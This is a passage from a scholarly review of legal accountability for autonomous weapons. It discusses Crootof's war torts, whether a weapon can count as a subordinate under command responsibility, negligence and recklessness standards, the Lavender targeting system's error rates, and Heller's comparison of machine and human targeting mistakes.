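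Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime. She argues that war involves so many fatal accidents that every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. It would also be hard to confine the rule to autonomous weapons when careless use of other weapons does just as much harm. Like Sparrow, whom she cites, she thinks it unjust to punish people for what a weapon unpredictably did, but she doesn't conclude that armies should give up autonomous weapons.

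Crootof probably exaggerates the danger of punishing negligence. As she acknowledges, courts already apply something like gross negligence to commanders who fail to control their troops, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. A rule limited to gross negligence could punish an official who accepted a weapon without any tests and spare a commander who made an ordinary mistake. Her objections still matter for Jain because, as Danaher reads Jain, courts would need recklessness or negligence standards to deal with emergent autonomy, and Crootof would accept only recklessness.

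### War torts

Crootof proposes holding states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can claim compensation. Much of the necessary law already exists, since a state that breaches an international obligation must make full reparation. Crootof would attribute whatever an autonomous weapon does to the state that deploys it.

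She would also make the state strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She thinks proving this would be nearly impossible because so many people are involved in designing, building and using the weapon. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less, because even a careful state would pay for accidents. In the 200-strike case, the state would owe the family's relatives compensation. It could expect one such mistake per campaign, or one every two campaigns if better sensors halved the error rate.

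The *Vincennes* case gives some support to the idea that states will pay if they don't have to admit to a crime. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. It also paid civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq about $32 million between 2001 and the spring of 2007, according to a press report that Crootof cites.

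But these payments were voluntary, and a state willing to make them may still refuse a legal duty to pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent. In 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general, and the United States, Russia and China did not. Crootof suggests a specialised tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims. She argues that states should want this because, after a disaster, the public will demand that someone be held responsible, and courts may otherwise stretch criminal law to find a culprit. That may be true, but a government that expects to be sued often could still prefer that risk to a tribunal.

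Another limit of the 2016 proposal is that it covers only violations of the law. If a court found that the strike on the family was an honest mistake and therefore lawful, the state would owe them nothing. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever weapon caused it. She uses the term "accountability gap" more broadly than Jain, to include the lack of a remedy for lawful harm. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), she criticises creating a new claims body for each crisis, such as the one proposed for Ukraine, because each body helps only a limited group of victims.

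Jain and Crootof describe the problem in almost the same way. Jain calls the conduct of autonomous weapons "inherently unpredictable and dangerous", and Crootof uses the same words for the weapons. Both want civil liability alongside criminal liability. But Jain looks for individuals to hold responsible, while Crootof treats the state as a stand-in for the designers, manufacturers, programmers and users.

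Crootof's war torts deal with a problem that Jain's web leaves open. If several people had each been slightly careless, the relatives would not have to work out who contributed what, because the state would owe the whole amount. But they might never learn who was at fault, which would satisfy neither Sparrow nor Human Rights Watch. However, Crootof accepts that the same act can be both a war crime and a war tort, so a state could compensate the family while a prosecutor pursued a commander who had ignored a warning.

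## How later scholars have used and disputed Jain's argument

Danaher explains Jain's chapter at length because he thinks it supplies something the philosophers' debate has lacked. Spadaro cites two of its pages in a footnote, as an example of an approach to command responsibility that she rejects.

Danaher writes that philosophers have argued a great deal about Sparrow's claim but have often left out the law, which has long dealt with people who use others to do harm. Legal theorists have also debated whether the relevant doctrines are fair and how to improve them, so philosophers can borrow those arguments along with the doctrines. Danaher sees one gap between the machine and the crime, because a machine cannot be responsible, and another between the officer and the machine, because the officer may not have foreseen or controlled what it did. He uses Jain's chapter only to address the second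 gap. He calls the chapter a "thorough overview" but does not conclude that it closes the gap.

Spadaro groups Jain with the legal scholar Peter Margulies as writers who propose new versions of command responsibility to accommodate "some forms of machine criminality". Danaher, by contrast, describes Jain as setting out the ordinary elements of command responsibility, and he mentions no proposal to change them. Even if Spadaro is right, her description fits only one of Jain's routes to responsibility, so her criticism doesn't apply to Jain's whole chapter.

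The other works below are relevant to Jain's argument but are not replies to it. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, do not cite her, although they cite another chapter from the same book. In an article about cyber weapons, a citation of "Jain" may well refer instead to Abhimanyu George Jain's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021).

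### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that it can. Their example of an autonomous cyber weapon is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin too fast, while it fed the staff false readings. (They acknowledge that this did not happen during an armed conflict.)

An army directs its soldiers through orders, training, monitoring and correction. Soldiers make some decisions of their own under this direction but are still subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias think the same is true of an autonomous weapon, except that the commander controls it by technical means. They go through ten signs of effective control that ICC trial judges listed in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and find that most fit. A commander can give the weapon orders, monitor it, limit where it operates and withdraw it.

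Nobody can punish a weapon, but the judges in Bemba's case defined "repress" broadly, with words such as "subdue" and "restrain". Buchan and Tsagourias therefore think a commander can repress a weapon's crimes by having it repaired or taking it out of service.

They also answer the objection that a weapon has no mental state. Their preferred answer is that the criminal act is enough, even without a guilty mind. If a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians, a court may excuse the soldier and still convict a commander who failed to prevent the killing. They think a commander can likewise be held responsible for a weapon's attack on civilians. They also consider whether a weapon could have a kind of knowledge, since its sensors register its surroundings and its code determines how it responds.

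This theory has limits that matter for Jain's strong autonomy. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a commander still controls a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way, but not a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal. Danaher turned to command responsibility specifically to deal with weapons that exceed their orders. If a weapon terrifies a village to end a battle sooner, it is hard to say whether it has gone rogue or merely chosen a forbidden means to the commander's goal. Control is also doubtful when nobody can communicate with the weapon. Stuxnet's operators could not communicate with it because the network at Natanz was not connected to the internet.

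Spadaro rejects treating autonomous weapons as subordinates. She points out that commanders limit and withdraw all their weapons, but nobody calls the other weapons subordinates. She argues that control over a tool is different in kind from control over a person, and that several of the signs of control in Bemba's case, such as the power to promote people or a shared ideology, make sense only for human beings.

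She also argues that a commander lacks effective control over a weapon because the commander could never punish it or hand it over to prosecutors. This doesn't seem to follow, because preventing, repressing and reporting crimes are alternatives in the ICC's definition of effective control. A commander who can switch the weapon off appears to meet that definition.

Her objection that there is no underlying crime is harder to answer. The impaired soldier is an exception among people who can normally form criminal intent, whereas no machine can. Buchan and Tsagourias reply, in effect, that command responsibility punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty, which is how the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia understood it. But they acknowledge that the ICC treaty makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, and Spadaro cites a commentary that says this is the prevailing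 view among judges and scholars.

Their argument may also be too broad. If the act alone is enough for a crime, a pilot's honest mistake about the family's vehicle in the 200-strike case would also be a crime, and the pilot's commander could be held responsible for it.

Spadaro therefore has the better reading of existing law, but her argument against changing it is less convincing. She fears that a reformed doctrine would make anyone in apparent control of a weapon liable without fault, but Buchan and Tsagourias would convict only commanders who knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures.

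### What remains of Jain's routes

Spadaro's objections largely do not apply to indirect perpetration. As she notes, it concerns someone who uses another as a "tool", and the Rome Statute applies it whether or not the other person is criminally responsible, so the machine's lack of guilt is no obstacle. The Statute's use of the word "person" is still an obstacle, but one that Paola Gaeta would remove, if Justice in Conflict reports her correctly.

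Gaeta led a Swiss-funded research project from which Spadaro's article also came. In their *Introduction* to its results, Gaeta and Bo say the project examined the specific difficulties autonomous weapons create for convicting individuals of war crimes. The title of Gaeta's 2023 article, *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, raises a question to be settled before considering indirect perpetration. If a strike is legally the act of whoever launched it, as with a time bomb, a court needs no intermediary.

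Command responsibility still applies only where the subordinate is human. Spadaro accepts that no one may be criminally responsible for a weapon's first unlawful malfunction. But after that, the operators and their superior are on notice, and the superior may have to suspend the weapon's use until it is reprogrammed. A superior who fails to act can be guilty if an operator then commits a war crime with the required mental element.

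This does not help much in the 200-strike case, because the operator learns little from the first mistake that was not already in the test report. When launching the next strike, the operator is still not virtually certain that it will hit civilians. If the operator knew that the weapon attacked every minibus, as in the earlier example, the next strike could be a crime, and a commander who neglected to read the reports could be guilty too.

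*I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users can remain ignorant of a weapon's risks even after it has harmed civilians. For example, a commander may know that the weapon misidentified one vehicle in heavy rain but have no idea that it will misidentify another in dust.

### How much fault should be enough?

Marta Bo, who also co-wrote *Retaining Human Responsibility*, gives a reason to doubt that a recklessness standard would do much to cover Jain's emergent autonomy. Her *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) considers the war crime of attacking civilians when soldiers use semi-autonomous weapons or choose targets with the help of AI. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she finds that in most such situations even *dolus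 eventualis* might not be enough for a conviction, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge risks.

*Dolus eventualis* still requires foresight, and someone who trusts the machine may never foresee the harm. Bo's finding wouldn't help the commander of the 200 strikes, who has read the error rate, but it could help an operator who saw only a high-confidence label on a screen. Lowering the mental element for perpetration might therefore lead to fewer additional convictions than Jain's readers would expect.

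Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives an example in which the difference between recklessness and negligence decides the case. Someone programs a weapon to attack a tank, but it attacks a bus full of civilians, and the operator fails to stop it. An operator who foresaw the danger and let the attack continue may be reckless, while one who never noticed it is at most negligent. Both are also harder to convict than someone who aimed the weapon, because they caused harm by failing to act.

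Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, would punish the negligent operator as well. He proposes a new crime, "Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems", for people and companies that design, deploy or control these weapons. It would apply if their negligence caused unlawful harm or created a substantial risk of it, so a prosecutor would not always have to wait for someone to die. To decide whether harm was foreseeable, Vuletić would have courts ask:

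1. Did the accused know the weapon's limits and risks, or would a reasonable person in the same position have known them?
2. Did the accused take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, such as testing, human oversight or a way to shut the weapon down?
3. After deployment, did the accused monitor the weapon and respond to signs of trouble?

In the 200-strike case, the commander knew the error rate, so the verdict would depend on what they did to reduce the risk and how quickly they reacted to the first mistake. Unlike command responsibility, the crime would also cover programmers who tested the weapon only on military vehicles. This is its main advantage for anyone who wants Jain's web to include more than commanders.

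The proposal leaves some problems unresolved. Vuletić describes the crime as one of negligence, but parts of his test refer to "reckless disregard", a more serious fault. He would add the crime to the Rome Statute, where it would conflict with the general requirement of intent and knowledge, and he expects states to resist an amendment. Since the ICC can try only natural persons, prosecuting companies there would require a further change.

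Like Danaher, Vuletić worries about deterring useful work, and he thinks broad criminal liability could drive skilled people out of the field. His test partly addresses this concern, because a programmer or commander can avoid conviction by testing the weapon, limiting its use and responding to errors. The test would therefore mostly deter careless use. But much depends on how courts judge precautions for a new weapon, and a cautious engineer might still avoid the work while that remains uncertain.

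Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, oppose going further and dropping the fault requirement altogether. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake had based strict criminal liability on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its widest form makes members of a criminal group guilty of further crimes that were a foreseeable result of their plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that foreseeability is itself a requirement of fault. They add that the Rome Statute does not include this form of the doctrine and that the UN-backed court in Cambodia rejected it. These objections do not apply to Crootof's war torts, which impose no punishment.

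Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt existing doctrines. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" whose commanders include developers and procurement officers as well as officers in the field. Their proposal is open to Spadaro's objections. It also goes well beyond the position of Buchan and Tsagourias, who say that developers and the officials who authorise a weapon do not have effective control over it.

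They would also treat people who knowingly rely on a risky system as accessories to its crimes. Their model is Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 of contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro by supplying weapons to a group he knew would commit crimes. But the commander of the 200 strikes has no such group to assist. Everyone involved wants to hit military vehicles, and the weapon has no criminal purpose for anyone to contribute to. Katanga's case would be a better model for an engineer who helps an army he knows is planning to bomb civilians.

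Scharf and Bazzy write mainly about systems that recommend targets for humans to approve, which are not autonomous weapons. Israel has used one of them, Lavender, in Gaza. According to press reports, it flagged as many as 37,000 men as potential militants and was wrong up to 10% of the time. Such a high rate could make even the strict standard of knowledge relevant. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a batch of 44 contains at least one error is

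1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99, or about 99%.

The weapon in the 200-strike case would need 919 strikes to reach that figure. An officer who approves dozens of Lavender's recommendations with hardly any checking might therefore be virtually certain that some are wrong, if a court considers the whole batch rather than each target separately.

### Do human mistakes leave the same gap?

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, doubts that the gap is a good reason to object to autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. In his view, an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets because they don't have human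 biases and emotions.

Whether the weapon makes the gap larger depends on whether we count the unlawful attacks that go unpunished or the share that lead to a conviction. Take again the pilots who would make four mistakes in 200 strikes, compared with the weapon's one. Suppose all these mistakes unlawfully kill civilians, and one of the pilots' four is reckless enough for a national court to convict the pilot. Three of the pilots' unlawful attacks then go unpunished, compared with one of the weapon's. But 25% of the pilots' unlawful attacks lead to a conviction, while none of the weapon's do. Someone who mainly wants fewer unpunished deaths should prefer the weapon, though someone who thinks, like Sparrow, that every army owes the victims someone who can be held responsible may still object to it.

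Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers Heller directly. She agrees that a gap already exists and says it extends further than he mentions, but she denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to the law of war crimes, which is mainly aimed at intended harm, and partly to governments' lack of will to deal with unintended harm. She quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The officer who estimated the casualties may feel the commander forced the estimate, while the commander believes the information was good. Calling the result a "mistake" can then hide a failure of the whole system.

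This doesn't refute Heller's comparison, because an army can have an indefensible gap with human pilots and a smaller one with autonomous weapons. Bo raises a stronger objection when she questions whether anyone can make the comparison. Armies keep much of the relevant information secret, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody has figures like the pilots' rate of one in 50. A weapon's measured accuracy also depends on the data its testers used and may not hold in a different war.

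She also objects that humans and machines increasingly select targets together. One source told reporters that staff spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, only to check that the target was male. If the man was a civilian, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the error, because the programmers chose what counted as suspicious, the software applied their criteria and the officer approved the target.

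Bo's description is close to Jain's idea that a weapon's conduct is closely tied to the actions of many people. It also shows the danger of lowering the mental element only for commanders. Bo reports that in some air accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A commander could likewise be convicted for an error that other people had built into the weapon years before.
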